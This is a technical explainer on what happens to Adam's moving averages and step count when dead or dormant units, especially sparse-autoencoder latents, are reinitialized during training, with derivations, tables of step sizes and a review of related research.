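# Optimizer state when dead units are reinitialized during training

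## Adam, dead units and what reinitializing one involves

To train a neural network, a program computes the gradient of the loss for each batch of training data. The gradient measures how much a small change in each weight would raise or lower the network's error, and an optimizer uses it to adjust the weights slightly. Adam, one of the most common optimizers, stores two running averages for every weight, one of past gradients and one of their squares, and uses them to compute each update.

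Researchers sometimes replace part of a network during training, commonly because a unit has died. A unit is one neuron of a hidden layer, together with its incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights, and it is dead when it no longer responds to any input. Reinitializing the unit means giving it new weights. This takes a few lines of code, but Adam's averages for the old weights remain in memory, and the researcher has to decide what to do with them.

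### Adam's update rule

Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, defined the rule. For a single weight θ with gradient g_t at step t, it reads:

```
m_t = β1·m_(t−1) + (1 − β1)·g_t
v_t = β2·v_(t−1) + (1 − β2)·g_t²
m̂_t = m_t / (1 − β1^t)
v̂_t = v_t / (1 − β2^t)
θ_t = θ_(t−1) − α·m̂_t / (√v̂_t + ε)
```

Both averages start at zero. The default settings are α = 0.001, β1 = 0.9, β2 = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸.

The first moment, m, is a running average of the gradient, which smooths out noise between batches. The second moment, v, is a running average of the squared gradient, so it tracks how large the gradients usually are. Dividing m by √v cancels the gradient's scale. If every gradient were a hundred times larger, m and √v would both grow a hundredfold and the step would stay the same. The step size therefore depends almost entirely on the learning rate α. A weight whose gradients keep the same sign moves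 by about α each step, while one whose gradients keep changing sign moves less, because positive and negative gradients cancel in m but not in v. Kingma and Ba note that a step can exceed the usual limit of about α when a weight's gradient has been zero at every step before the current one. A newly replaced unit can come close to that case.

Bias correction divides m by 1 − β1^t and v by 1 − β2^t. After the first step of training, m holds only a tenth of the gradient and v only a thousandth of its square, because both started from zero. At t = 1 the divisors are 0.1 and 0.001, so dividing by them restores both averages to full size. As t grows, the divisors approach 1 and the correction fades, after about 50 steps for m and about 5,000 for v. The correction depends only on t, so it is right only if m and v started from zero t steps ago. Resetting them to zero during training breaks that assumption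 unless t is reset too.

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. It usually has no other effect, but it matters when gradients are so small that √v̂ is no longer much larger than ε.

In each moving average, a gradient from k steps ago has weight (1 − β)β^k, which decays on a timescale of 1/(1 − β) steps. *Early Memory Selection for Balanced Adam* (2026) uses this measure and gets 10 steps for a rate of 0.9. *Second-Moment Memory in Coordinatewise Adam* (2026) applies the same formula to v and gets 1,000 steps at the default β2. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks*, prefer the half-life, log(0.5)/log(β), which is about 6.6 steps for m and 693 for v. By either measure, v's memory is about a hundred times as long as m's. If a weight's gradient drops to zero and stays there, after a hundred steps m has shrunk to less than a thirty-thousandth of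 its old value, while v is still at 90% of its old value.

### Why a dead unit gets no gradient

Most of the units in question use the rectified linear function, or ReLU, which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. Take a unit with incoming weights w, bias b and outgoing weights d. It computes z = w·x + b from its input x, outputs a = ReLU(z), and adds a·d to the next layer. Let δ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the vector that receives this contribution. The chain rule then gives three lines:

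```
∂L/∂d = a·δ
∂L/∂b = 1[z > 0]·(d·δ)
∂L/∂w = 1[z > 0]·(d·δ)·x
```

The symbol 1[z > 0] equals one when z is positive and zero otherwise. For a dead unit, z is never positive, so a and 1[z > 0] are zero on every input and all three gradients are zero in every batch. The outgoing weights get no gradient because the unit's output is zero, and the incoming weights and bias get none because ReLU is flat below zero. The same holds for a unit in a top-k layer, which keeps only its k largest values and sets the rest to zero, except that the condition z > 0 becomes "z is among the k largest". After the unit dies, Adam keeps moving its weights for a few dozen steps using what remains of m, and then the weights stop changing.

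Units can die easily. The simplest case Whitaker and Whitley (2023) give in *Synaptic Stripping* is a unit whose inputs are all positive and whose weights are all negative. They trained a small image classifier with two hidden layers of 1,024 units each and found that 1,010 of the 2,048 units were dead, which left only about 26% of the parameters attached to working units. Deleting a dead unit and all its weights doesn't change what the network computes, but having dead units reduces the network's capacity.

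### Sparse autoencoders

Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what the internal parts of a model do, meet dead units in large numbers. A single neuron of a language model often responds to unrelated things. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. To get cleaner parts, they trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network with one wide hidden layer that rebuilds the model's activation vector x from a few active hidden units, called latents:

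```
a = ReLU(W_e·(x − b_d) + b_e)
x̂ = W_d·a + b_d
L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·Σ a_i
```

The encoder matrix W_e has one row per latent, and the decoder matrix W_d has one column per latent. That column is the latent's dictionary vector, the direction it adds to the reconstruction x̂, and training holds it at unit length. The λ term penalizes activity, which keeps most latents at zero on any given input. It has no effect on a dead latent, because its derivative also contains the factor 1[z > 0]. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) dropped the penalty and used a = TopK(W_e·(x − b_d)), which fixes the number of active latents directly. The purpose of training the autoencoder is to find features, which are properties of the input that a latent responds to and that a person or a model can describe.

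Bricken and colleagues mostly studied an autoencoder with 4,096 latents, trained on a layer of 512 neurons. Gao and colleagues trained autoencoders with up to 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations. As many as 90% of their latents died without countermeasures, which reduced the share to 7% in the largest autoencoder. They also had to lower Adam's ε to 6.25 × 10⁻¹⁰, a sixteenth of the default. Their gradients, averaged over a batch of usually 131,072 tokens, can be so small that the default ε would be much larger than √v̂, and the gradient's scale would no longer cancel out of Adam's update.

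The death rate depends heavily on the data. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained identically configured autoencoders on several models and found almost no dead latents for GPT-2 but 72% for AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. They also found that a dead latent can recover without being reinitialized. Its own encoder weights receive zero gradient, but other parameters keep changing and can revive it. The bias b_d is shared by all latents and still receives gradient through the reconstruction, so its updates shift every latent's z. On synthetic data, latents that had a positive z but lost the top-k competition came back within about 200,000 steps, as their live competitors shrank. Latents with a negative z on every input recovered much more slowly, and did not recover at all when Simon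 and colleagues froze the bias. In the hardest settings, where the mean of the activations was at least 30 times their spread, 75–90% of latents were still dead after 2 million steps. Waiting for dead latents to recover is therefore unreliable, and reinitialization is one alternative.

### Dead and dormant

Whether a unit counts as dead depends on the window of data used to check it. Bricken and colleagues require 12,500 training steps without activity, which at their batch size is about 102 million activation vectors. Gao and colleagues require 10 million tokens, which at a batch size of 131,072 is about 76 steps. Some units that count as dead under such a rule do fire, but too rarely for the window to catch. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a synthetic-data test suite for autoencoders, reports such latents with its own window.

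A dormant unit is one whose average activation is small for its layer. The term comes from reinforcement learning, in which a network learns to act from rewards. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give unit i a score equal to its mean absolute activation divided by the mean over all units of the layer:

```
s_i = E|h_i(x)| / ( (1/H)·Σ_k E|h_k(x)| )
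```

Here h_i(x) is the unit's activation on input x, and H is the number of units in the layer. A unit is τ-dormant if its score is at most τ. When τ = 0, only units with no activity are dormant, which for ReLU units means dead ones. In their game-playing experiments, Sokar and colleagues mostly used τ = 0.025 or 0.1, so they also replaced weakly active units that could still receive gradient.

Sokar and colleagues found evidence that inactive units tend to stay inactive. They tracked units with τ = 0 and found a growing overlap between those inactive now and those inactive earlier in training. They also removed such units permanently and saw no loss in performance. The overlap is more direct evidence, since a unit could become active again and still contribute nothing to performance. In a side experiment, they replaced ReLU with leaky ReLU, which keeps a small slope below zero so that the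 gradient doesn't vanish there, and the number of dormant units fell only slightly. The zero gradient explains why a dead ReLU unit stays dead, but it doesn't fully explain dormancy.

Other researchers count how often a unit fires and ignore how strongly. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) track the units that are active less than 1% of the time. That rule would be useless for a sparse autoencoder, whose latents are meant to fire rarely. Bricken and colleagues judged almost all the latents interpretable in a group that fired on roughly one token in 100,000, but almost none in a group that fired on about one token in 10 million.

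### What a replacement leaves behind

In a sparse autoencoder, latent i consists of row i of W_e, entry i of b_e and column i of W_d. For activations of length 512, that makes 1,025 numbers. Adam stores a value of m and a value of v for each, another 2,050 numbers, in separate arrays of the same shape as the weights. Writing new values into the row, the bias and the column leaves those arrays unchanged. It also leaves the step count t unchanged, which standard implementations share across all units in a weight tensor. The new weights therefore start with stale state, meaning averages based on the old weights' gradients.

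How stale Adam's averages are depends on why the unit was replaced. A dormant unit may have been receiving gradient until then, so both averages, m and v, can be at full strength. For a dead unit, m is practically gone, and how much of v remains depends on the length of the window. With the default decay rates and no auxiliary loss giving the unit gradient in the meantime, v keeps about 93% of its value over 76 steps and about four millionths of it over 12,500.

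Sevetlidis and Pavlidis classify Adam's averages as visible state, which an experimenter can log, carry over or set to zero independently of the weights. *Matched Specialization, Different Adaptation* (2026) defines a full reset as one that changes m, v and the step counter together. In one of its experiments, pairs of networks descended from a common ancestor kept their weights but exchanged either m or v. Exchanging v reversed the sign of the difference between the two networks' responses over the next ten updates, while exchanging m barely changed those responses. These exchanges covered whole networks, so they do not show what happens to a single new unit among thousands of old ones.

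Researchers in three fields have encountered the problem, mostly independently. In sparse training, where most weights are absent and the program periodically removes some and activates others, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Efficient LLM Training with Dynamic Sparsity*, traced sudden jumps in the loss to regrown weights that had no optimizer history and took oversized first steps. In continual and reinforcement learning, Dohare and colleagues keep reinitializing a small share of little-used units to counter loss of plasticity, a network's declining ability to learn new data. Sokar and colleagues recycle dormant units, and their published algorithm lists changes to the weights but includes nothing about Adam's averages. In interpretability, Bricken and colleagues resample dead latents from badly reconstructed inputs, and their recipe explicitly resets Adam's parameters for every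 weight and bias it modifies.

Stale averages may also help cause units to die. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) lists stale momentum as one of the root causes of dead latents and addresses it with SparseAdam, a variant of Adam that updates a latent's weights and averages only on steps when the latent is active.

Two questions remain. The first is which treatment of m, v and t lets the new unit train well without disturbing its neighbours. The second is whether the treatment changes which features the new latents end up with. This matters because people train sparse autoencoders to interpret their features, and two runs could reach the same loss with different dictionary vectors. Bricken and colleagues report that resampling as a whole lowered the loss and raised the number of likely interpretable features. But they support their training choices with intuition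 and anecdotal evidence rather than rigorous ablations, so we cannot tell from their results how much of that gain, if any, came from resetting Adam.

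## Checking whether the optimizer is killing the units

If Adam's updates killed a unit, they may also kill its replacement, no matter how carefully the researcher resets m, v and t. So it helps to find out why units die before replacing them. Two groups have argued, for different reasons, that Adam kills units that simpler optimizers leave alive. One explanation contains an error that affects the choice of remedy.

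### Stale momentum

Bricken, Davies and colleagues (2023) named the problem "stale momentum" in *Sparse Distributed Memory is a Continual Learner*. They were training a top-k network with one hidden layer to learn a series of tasks without forgetting the earlier ones. Many units in such a network get no gradient from a given batch. The paper's example is a unit that is active for three batches, silent for ten and then active for two. During the silence its gradient is zero but m is not, so Adam keeps moving the weights in a direction that the current data doesn't support. When the unit fires again, the old m is still part of the update, and Bricken and colleagues also say that the first new updates are much too large. Either effect could kill the unit by pushing it out of the top k on every input.

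If a weight is moving by α per step when its unit stops activating, the remaining momentum m moves it by about another 9α, nearly all of it within 40 steps.

The second effect depends on how long the silences last. Suppose a weight gets a gradient of constant size and sign once every T steps, late enough in training that bias correction no longer matters. With the default β1 and β2, Adam's update rule then gives these movements:

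| Steps from one gradient to the next (T) | Step when the gradient arrives | Total movement before the next gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0α | 1.0α |
| 10 | 0.5α | 3.2α |
| 100 | 1.0α | 9.8α |
| 1,000 | 2.5α | 25α |
| 10,000 | 3.2α | 32α |

Up to a few hundred steps, the total is close to √T times α. A rarely active unit moves less per training step than a busy one, but each movement is based on a single batch, and most of it happens after the gradient has returned to zero. The learning rate determines whether this is dangerous. If all 512 incoming weights of a unit move by 25α, the weight vector shifts by about 0.57 at α = 0.001, which is more than half the length of a vector of norm 1, but by 0.03 at α = 0.00005.

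With larger batches, a rarely firing latent goes fewer steps between gradients. A latent that fires on one token in 10 million gets a gradient about every 1,200 steps with batches of 8,192 tokens, but about every 76 steps with batches of 131,072. A latent that fires on one token in 100,000 gets one about every 12 steps with the smaller batches and in most steps with the larger ones.

### What enlarges the updates

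Adam divides each update by √v, so a large v makes the update smaller. Bricken and colleagues write instead that √v decays slowly, stays large long after m has shrunk, and so makes new gradients explode. In their own example, ten silent steps leave v at 99% of its value when β2 is 0.999, so the denominator can't enlarge the update. Updates grow when v decays, which takes a long silence. If a unit was active in every batch before falling silent, its first step back exceeds α only after about 4,700 silent steps.

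They also ran a toy experiment on a single weight. They fed it gradients of 0.2 at chosen steps, with zeros in between, and recorded each optimizer's update before multiplying it by the learning rate. After a long run of zeros, a gradient of 0.2 produced an update of 1 with Adam and 10 with RMSProp, which divides the gradient by √v but keeps no m. They report these as fivefold and fiftyfold amplification of the gradient.

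That amplification figure compares a normalized step with a raw gradient, so it depends on the gradient's size. It would be fiftyfold with gradients of 0.02, and with gradients of 2 it would become a reduction by half. Adam's update is also 1 when the gradient is steady, whatever the gradient's size. Relative to each optimizer's own steady update, RMSProp's first step after the gap is ten times too large, while Adam's isn't enlarged. If the gradient persists, Adam's next steps grow to about twice the steady size.

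These multiples hold for β2 = 0.99, the value in the paper's equations, although its prose gives 0.999. The equations also omit the exponent t from the bias correction, so they divide m by 1 − β1 and v by 1 − β2 at every step. At β2 = 0.99 this error cancels, because 1 − 0.9 and √(1 − 0.99) are both 0.1. At β2 = 0.999 it would make every late update about a third of its proper size. The correct formula with β2 = 0.999 gives the 3.2α in the table's last row, so Adam does enlarge the first step after a very long run of zero gradients, but by much less than RMSProp does.

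### Deaths under four optimizers

The training runs in the same paper are better evidence than the explanation. Bricken and colleagues trained their top-k network directly on the pixels of CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. All units were active at the start, and the number allowed to be active fell gradually to k by around epoch 200. From then on, Adam and RMSProp steadily killed units, leaving them inactive on every training and validation image. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, which keeps a running average like Adam's m but has no v, killed none.

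The same split appeared in an ordinary ReLU network trained on the same pixels. Adam and RMSProp killed up to 95% of its units, while SGD killed none, with or without momentum. The deaths affected accuracy only slightly, so someone watching the usual training curves could easily have missed them.

Comparing the four optimizers is useful because SGD keeps neither average, SGD with momentum keeps only m, RMSProp keeps only v, and Adam keeps both. The deaths are associated with v. Bricken and colleagues also measured the updates applied to inactive units. Adam's were the largest, though still 5–10 times smaller than the average for active units, and RMSProp applied none. Since many units died under RMSProp without being updated while inactive, drift on old momentum can't be the main cause. The researchers agree and put more weight on the oversized updates that follow a period of inactivity,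 so the term "stale momentum" describes the lesser of the two effects.

It is less clear that silences are the cause. The evidence from training is a plot of updates to one unit, chosen as representative of ten, in which spikes tended to follow quiet periods. Silences also don't explain the ReLU result well, because a ReLU unit that fires on only 1% of inputs still gets a gradient in 72% of batches of 128, so it has no long silences until it is nearly dead. The data matters too, since no units died under Adam or RMSProp when the top-k network was trained on 256-number summaries of images instead of raw pixels.

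### Noise at full step size

*Maxwell's Demon at Work* (Dufort-Labbé, D'Oro and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation that does not depend on silent periods. The researchers were looking for ways to encourage units to die so that they could remove them and shrink the network. In a ResNet-18, an image classifier with 3,904 convolutional filters, they found more dead filters after training with Adam than with SGD with momentum. Over 99% of the filters that died under Adam never revived, while about 75% of those that died under SGD with momentum were still dead at the end.

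They suspect that the units that die get very small gradients, mostly noise from the choice of batch. The weights of such a unit drift randomly, and if they reach a region where the unit is inactive on every input, its gradient becomes zero and the drift stops. They tested this part of the idea without Adam. In a small network trained on 10,000 images of handwritten digits, they subtracted the full-data gradient from each batch's gradient and trained on the remaining noise alone. About as many units died as in normal training. Far fewer units ended up dead when they applied random noise to all units, including dead ones, because that noise could also revive them.

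They did not test their hypothesis about Adam's role, and part of their reasoning is wrong. They argue that v becomes so small for these units that ε dominates the denominator, "effectively multiplying the learning rate by ε". The formula divides by ε, and when ε is larger than √v̂, it usually keeps the step smaller than α.

The rest of the idea holds up without that step. Adam divides out the size of the noise. If a weight's gradient is pure noise, Adam moves it by about α√t over t steps, however faint the noise is, while SGD moves it in proportion to the noise. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues model a dying unit as a random walk that stops for good when it reaches zero. Putting Adam's spread into their formula gives the chance that a weight starting at w_0 hasn't reached zero:

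```
P(alive after t steps) = erf( w_0 / (α·√(2t)) )
```

Here erf is the error function, which rises from 0 to 1. With α = 0.001 and w_0 = 0.1, the chance of survival is 68% after 10,000 steps and 25% after 100,000. A real unit has many weights and usually some useful gradient to hold it in place, so these figures only show that faint noise can kill a unit within an ordinary training run.

Regularization can kill units in a similar way. If the loss includes a penalty on squared weights, a unit with almost no gradient from the data still gets one from the penalty, and Adam scales it up to nearly a full step towards zero. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues chose this form because it produced more dead units than weight decay applied outside Adam's averages, so the latter is the better choice for keeping units alive.

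### Setting β1 to zero

With β1 = 0, m is the current gradient, so a silent unit stops moving at once. This removes the drift during silence but not the enlarged update after it. After a very long silence, the weight takes one step of about 32α instead of a first step of 3.2α followed by a long series of smaller ones, and the total movement is almost the same. Adam with β1 = 0 is RMSProp with bias correction, and RMSProp was one of the two optimizers that killed units in the CIFAR10 runs.

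People training sparse autoencoders have tried setting β1 to zero. The February 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, a series of informal research notes, listed β1 among the changes that had improved training. Google DeepMind's *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, published that April, describes a replication at three sites in a small language model. Setting β1 to zero typically gave a better trade-off between the number of active latents and how well the model performed with the reconstructed activations, and it never did worse than β1 = 0.99. The team made zero its default. But Kingma and Ba's default is 0.9, and at 0.99 m averages gradients over about ten times as many steps, so we can't tell from this comparison how zero does against the usual setting. The team also didn't report how many latents were dead with β1 at zero.

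In the March issue, Anthropic withdrew the advice. After the team fixed bugs and made other changes that lowered the loss, β1 no longer made a meaningful difference. In April, Anthropic published a recipe with the standard β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.999. The team no longer resampled, and fewer than 1% of latents were dead (silent for 10 million samples) at the end of training. The recipe has a default learning rate of 0.00005, clips large gradients, lets the lengths of the dictionary vectors vary, and raises the sparsity penalty from zero over the first 5% of training. The team did not test every change separately, so we don't know which ones kept the latents alive.

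This is strong evidence that ordinary Adam doesn't have to kill large numbers of latents. The low learning rate α may be part of the reason, since every movement in the table above is proportional to it. A later recipe, posted in January 2025 on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, keeps the same β1 and β2. Its writers think the initial values of the encoder biases are important for avoiding dead latents.

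### Other changes to the optimizer

A larger ε limits how far Adam can scale up small gradients. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues expect this to reduce deaths and point out that reinforcement learning researchers often raise ε, but they did not test it. The effect of ε depends on the size of the gradients. If a unit receives a gradient of 10⁻⁴ after a very long period of zero gradients, √v is about 3 × 10⁻⁶, so the default ε of 10⁻⁸ has almost no effect, while an ε of 10⁻⁶ shrinks the step by about a quarter. In a sparse autoencoder, raising ε conflicts with Gao and colleagues' decision to lower it. A higher ε might protect a rare latent from noise but also stop it from learning.

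SGD doesn't use v, and it has the best record in the CIFAR10 experiments. Bricken and colleagues recommend SGD with momentum for initial training, where changing the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.09 killed no additional units, and plain SGD for learning later tasks. Plain SGD is sensitive to the learning rate. When they set it too low, units didn't reach the data before the top-k competition began, and died. A sparse autoencoder would probably be harder to train with SGD. A latent that fires a thousand times less often than another gets a far smaller average gradient, and SGD doesn't compensate for that. Muon and Signum also keep no v.

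Another option is lazy Adam, which leaves a silent unit's weights, m and v unchanged. PyTorch offers it as SparseAdam, and *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* uses it. Bricken and colleagues expected lazy Adam to stop the drift but not the oversized updates. If v's decay causes those updates, they were wrong about the updates, because v doesn't decay during a silence under lazy Adam. But m doesn't decay either, so when the unit fires again, the update still includes 90% of the old m, even if it dates from thousands of steps ago. Combining lazy updates with β1 = 0 would fix both problems in theory, but Bricken and colleagues left experiments with sparse optimizers to later work.

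With lazy Adam, m and v don't decay while a unit is dead, so its replacement weights start with all of the old state unless the researcher clears it.

A learning-rate warm-up, which raises α from near zero over the first steps of training, helps reduce deaths at the start. Adam's first step moves every weight with a nonzero gradient by about α, in a direction set by a single batch. Some people who train sparse autoencoders added a short warm-up because Adam was killing too many latents in the first few steps. Warm-up has no effect on units that die later.

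### What to log

Some deaths have little to do with the optimizer. In its February notes, Anthropic attributed a large group of almost-dead latents to the sparsity penalty, which pushed them towards zero before they found a useful direction. A large mean in the activations can also leave latents dead from the start, and subtracting it from the data prevents this. To tell these cases apart from deaths caused by Adam, a researcher can record the following:

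- The number of dead units over time. In the CIFAR10 runs, a learning rate that was too low produced a sudden jump when the top-k rule took effect and then a plateau, while Adam and RMSProp went on killing units. A burst in the first few steps suggests a need for warm-up or better starting weights.
- The number of steps since each unit last had a nonzero gradient. If units die without any long silences beforehand, a decayed v isn't the cause.
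- The length of each unit's weight change, divided by α√n for n weights. Averaging this separately over silent steps, first steps after a silence and all other steps shows the drift and the enlargement directly.
- The root mean square of m̂/√v̂ over a unit's weights. With β1 = 0.9 it is about 0.23 for pure noise and close to 1 for a steady gradient. It is informative only for units that get a gradient in most batches, because a rare but perfectly consistent gradient also averages about 0.23.
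- The typical size of √v̂ compared with ε.
- The largest z of each unit on a fixed set of inputs. When it falls below zero, recomputing it with the unit's previous weights and bias shows whether the unit's own update was responsible or a change elsewhere, such as in the shared bias b_d.

If two causes both fit the logs, the researcher can save the weights and Adam's averages shortly before many units die, then train four copies from that checkpoint, all on the same batches. One copy runs unchanged, one skips weight updates for silent units, one keeps v from decaying while a unit is silent, and one uses a lower learning rate. If all four lose about the same number of units, the researcher should check the data, the penalty and the starting weights before attributing the deaths to Adam.

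## What Adam does in the first steps after a replacement

Once a unit has new weights, the size of its first updates depends on what the program did with m, v and the step count. A simple case gives exact answers. Suppose a researcher replaces the unit late in training, when the shared step count is above 5,000 or so and bias correction has faded, and every new weight then gets the same gradient g at each step. Let k be the number of steps since the replacement, and let m_old and v_old be the values in Adam's memory at that moment. Applying Adam's averaging rule k times gives:

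```
m_k = β1^k·m_old + (1 − β1^k)·g
v_k = β2^k·v_old + (1 − β2^k)·g²
```

With a shared step count, Adam uses these values almost unchanged, so the weight moves by about α·m_k/√v_k, ignoring ε for now. With a separate step count, Adam first divides m_k by 1 − β1^k and v_k by 1 − β2^k. The figures below use the default decay rates unless otherwise stated.

### Zeroing m and v

Setting m_old and v_old to zero leaves very little to calculate:

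```
shared count:  step = α·(1 − β1^k) / √(1 − β2^k)
own count:     step = α
```

When a replaced unit has its own step count, starting at its replacement, and its gradient is constant, Adam's step size is α at every step. This is because the two bias-correction divisors exactly cancel the factors that shrink the moving averages of the gradient and its square. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) works through the same case and finds that the corrected averages equal the true gradient and its square from the first step.

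With a shared step count, bias correction doesn't offset the reset of m and v. After one step, m is a tenth of the gradient and √v is about a thirty-second of its size, so the weight moves by 3.16α. Xiao and colleagues derive the same figure for regrown weights. If the gradient stays constant, m approaches its steady value in tens of steps while v takes thousands, so the step size peaks at 6.57α at step 12. It is still 3.24α at step 100 and 1.26α at step 1,000. Over those 1,000 steps, the weight would travel about 2,000α instead of 1,000α, with most of the extra distance coming after the peak.

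The gap between the update sizes under the two counts doesn't depend on the gradients being steady. *Simplifying Adam* (Laing and Orvieto, 2025) writes bias correction as a single factor that multiplies the whole update, √(1 − β2^t)/(1 − β1^t). If two weights with zeroed moments, one using each count, receive the same gradients, the shared count always gives the larger update, by the inverse of that factor. The ratio is 3.16 at step 1, 6.57 at step 12 and 3.24 at step 100.

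Zeroing both averages late in training while leaving the step count alone is equivalent to running Adam without bias correction on the new unit. Laing and Orvieto tested the effect of removing bias correction for a whole network from the start of training, using a language model with 160 million parameters trained on 2.5 billion tokens. At the default decay rates and a constant learning rate, removing it worsened the result. When the learning rate warmed up over the first tenth of training and then declined, the best result was the same with or without bias correction, but the model without it was more sensitive to the choice of learning rate. Their image classifiers showed no qualitative difference under either schedule. The constant-rate result is the closer match for a unit replaced mid-training, since warm-up is usually over by then, but a few new units among thousands of trained ones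 may well behave differently from an entirely new network.

The size of the first steps depends heavily on the decay rates. With β2 = 0.99, zeroing the moments but keeping the shared step count gives a first step of exactly α and a peak of 2.13α. With β2 = 0.95, the first step is 0.45α and the peak is 1.10α. If β1 and β2 are equal, the kth step is α·√(1 − β^k), which never exceeds α. Someone who trains with those settings could leave the count alone without noticing a problem, but the same code would give steps six times too large in a project with β2 = 0.999.

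### Five treatments compared

The next table gives the step size, in multiples of α, for a steady gradient. It includes two treatments described in detail below. One sets m to zero and fills v with typical values from live units, assumed here to have gradients the same size as the new unit's. The other zeroes both averages, gives the unit its own step count, and raises its learning rate linearly from α/10 to α over ten steps, as Xiao and colleagues do.

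| Treatment | Step 1 | Step 12 | Step 100 | Step 1,000 | Total over steps 1–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep m and v (unit dead for 12,500 steps) | 3.16 | 6.57 | 3.24 | 1.26 | 68 |
| Zero both, shared count | 3.16 | 6.57 | 3.24 | 1.26 | 68 |
| Zero both, own count | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 12 |
| Zero m, copy v, shared count | 0.10 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.5 |
| Zero both, own count, 10-step warm-up | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 7.5 |

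Real gradients are noisy. At the other extreme from a steady gradient is one whose size stays the same but whose sign is random at every step. As *Analyzing & Reducing the Need for Learning Rate Warmup in GPT Training* (2024) points out, gradients that don't line up shrink m but leave v unchanged. With both averages zeroed, the root mean square (RMS) of the step is:

```
shared count:  α·√( (1 − β1)/(1 + β1) · (1 − β1^(2k)) / (1 − β2^k) )
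own count:     α·√( (1 − β1)/(1 + β1) · (1 + β1^k) / (1 − β1^k) )
```

The last column below is the RMS distance between the weight's starting point and its position after 12 steps, again in multiples of α.

| Treatment, random signs | Step 1 | Step 12 | Step 100 | Step 1,000 | Distance after 12 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep both (dead for 12,500 steps), or zero both with a shared count | 3.16 | 2.01 | 0.74 | 0.29 | 23 |
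| Zero both, own count | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 4.2 |
| Zero m, copy v, shared count | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 1.7 |
| Zero both, own count, 10-step warm-up | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 2.3 |

When gradients are pure noise, a trained weight moves by about 0.23α per step. If a weight's moments are zeroed but it uses the shared step count, its first step is nearly fourteen times as large. This is also its largest step, because later gradients partly cancel in m.

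### How large a step can get

Kingma and Ba give 3.16α as an upper bound on Adam's step at the default rates, for a gradient that was zero until the current step. The 6.57α peak exceeds this bound because a gradient that persists after a long run of zeros can produce larger steps than one that appears only once.

Akrout and Tweed (2021), in *On a Conjecture Regarding the Adam Optimizer*, proved a bound that does hold, for any sequence of gradients:

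```
m²/v < β2/(β2 − β1²) · (1 − β1)²/(1 − β2)
```

At the default rates the right-hand side is 52.9, so no step with a shared count can exceed about 7.27α. A lemma in *Generalization error bounds for iterative learning algorithms with bounded updates* (2023) gives the same limit. A weight's step size approaches this limit when its gradient grows by about 11% per step, which makes m as large as possible for a given v. The steady gradient comes close, with a step of 6.57α.

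*Continuous-Time Analysis of Adaptive Optimization and Normalization* (Gould and Tanaka, 2024) derives a similar limit by treating training as a continuous process. The limit is about 7.47α at the default decay rates. Gould and Tanaka tested it on a transformer with 30 million parameters, recording the largest update to any weight under 64 combinations of decay rates, and the updates stayed within the predicted limits. The limit holds only when β2 is large enough relative to β1, and outside that range the largest updates grew exponentially.

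A second lemma by Akrout and Tweed shows that bias correction never makes a step larger when β2 is at least 2β1 − β1², a threshold of 0.99 for β1 = 0.9. At the default rates, giving a zeroed unit its own step count therefore never produces larger steps than keeping the existing count, whatever the gradients are. A similar argument applied to the corrected averages shows that the largest possible step with the unit's own count is 1.06α at step 12 and 2.24α at step 100, rising to 7.27α only after thousands of steps.

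Xiao and colleagues describe giving the unit its own step count as an "implicit warm-up" in which the update size grows gradually. That description comes from a looser bound on the update size, which grows roughly as α√k at step k and reaches 3.5α by step 12. The actual updates stay at α for a steady gradient and shrink from α to 0.23α for gradients with random signs. The unit's own count therefore prevents an overshoot, but it doesn't make the first updates small.

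Restarting the step count also helps less if the new unit gets no gradient for a long time. Suppose the count starts at the replacement and advances with every training step, but the new unit first gets a gradient at step 1,000. By then the correction has mostly faded, while m and v are still zero. The first step is 2.5α, and if the gradient persists, the step size peaks at 5.2α. This could easily happen to a latent that fires rarely. Holding the count at zero until the first nonzero gradient solves the problem exactly, because m and v then start from zero at the same moment as the count.

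### Copying v from live units

Instead of zeroing v, one can set it to an estimate of the value it will reach. If the estimate is right, the denominator is correct from the start, and with a shared step count and a steady gradient, the k-th step after the replacement is α·(1 − β1^k). With β1 = 0.9, the step size rises from 0.1α to 0.88α by step 20 as m builds up from zero, which gives a short warm-up.

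*Staged Training for Transformer Language Models* (2022) describes a related case, in which a trained model is grown into a larger one and Adam's m and v are expanded by matching rules. In initial experiments, re-estimating the optimizer state could take many training steps, and training could be unstable just after growth. But the added weights in that case derive from existing weights, so their gradients have a known relation to the existing weights' gradients. A reinitialized unit has no such relation to its neighbours, so the neighbours' v is only a guess at its own.

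Copying v from live units assumes that the new unit's gradients will be about as large as theirs, which can be wrong in either direction. If the live units' gradients are ten times smaller than the new unit's, the copied v is a hundred times too small, and the update grows to 5.1α at step 19, nearly as bad as zeroing. If they are ten times larger, the update is 0.07α at step 12, 0.11α at step 100 and only 0.16α at step 1,000. Sparse autoencoders are a hard case because their latents fire at very different rates. A mean of v over live latents mostly reflects the few most active ones, and a new latent with an average gradient a hundredth as large would still move less than 0.02α per step after 1,000 steps. Copying the median v would probably be safer.

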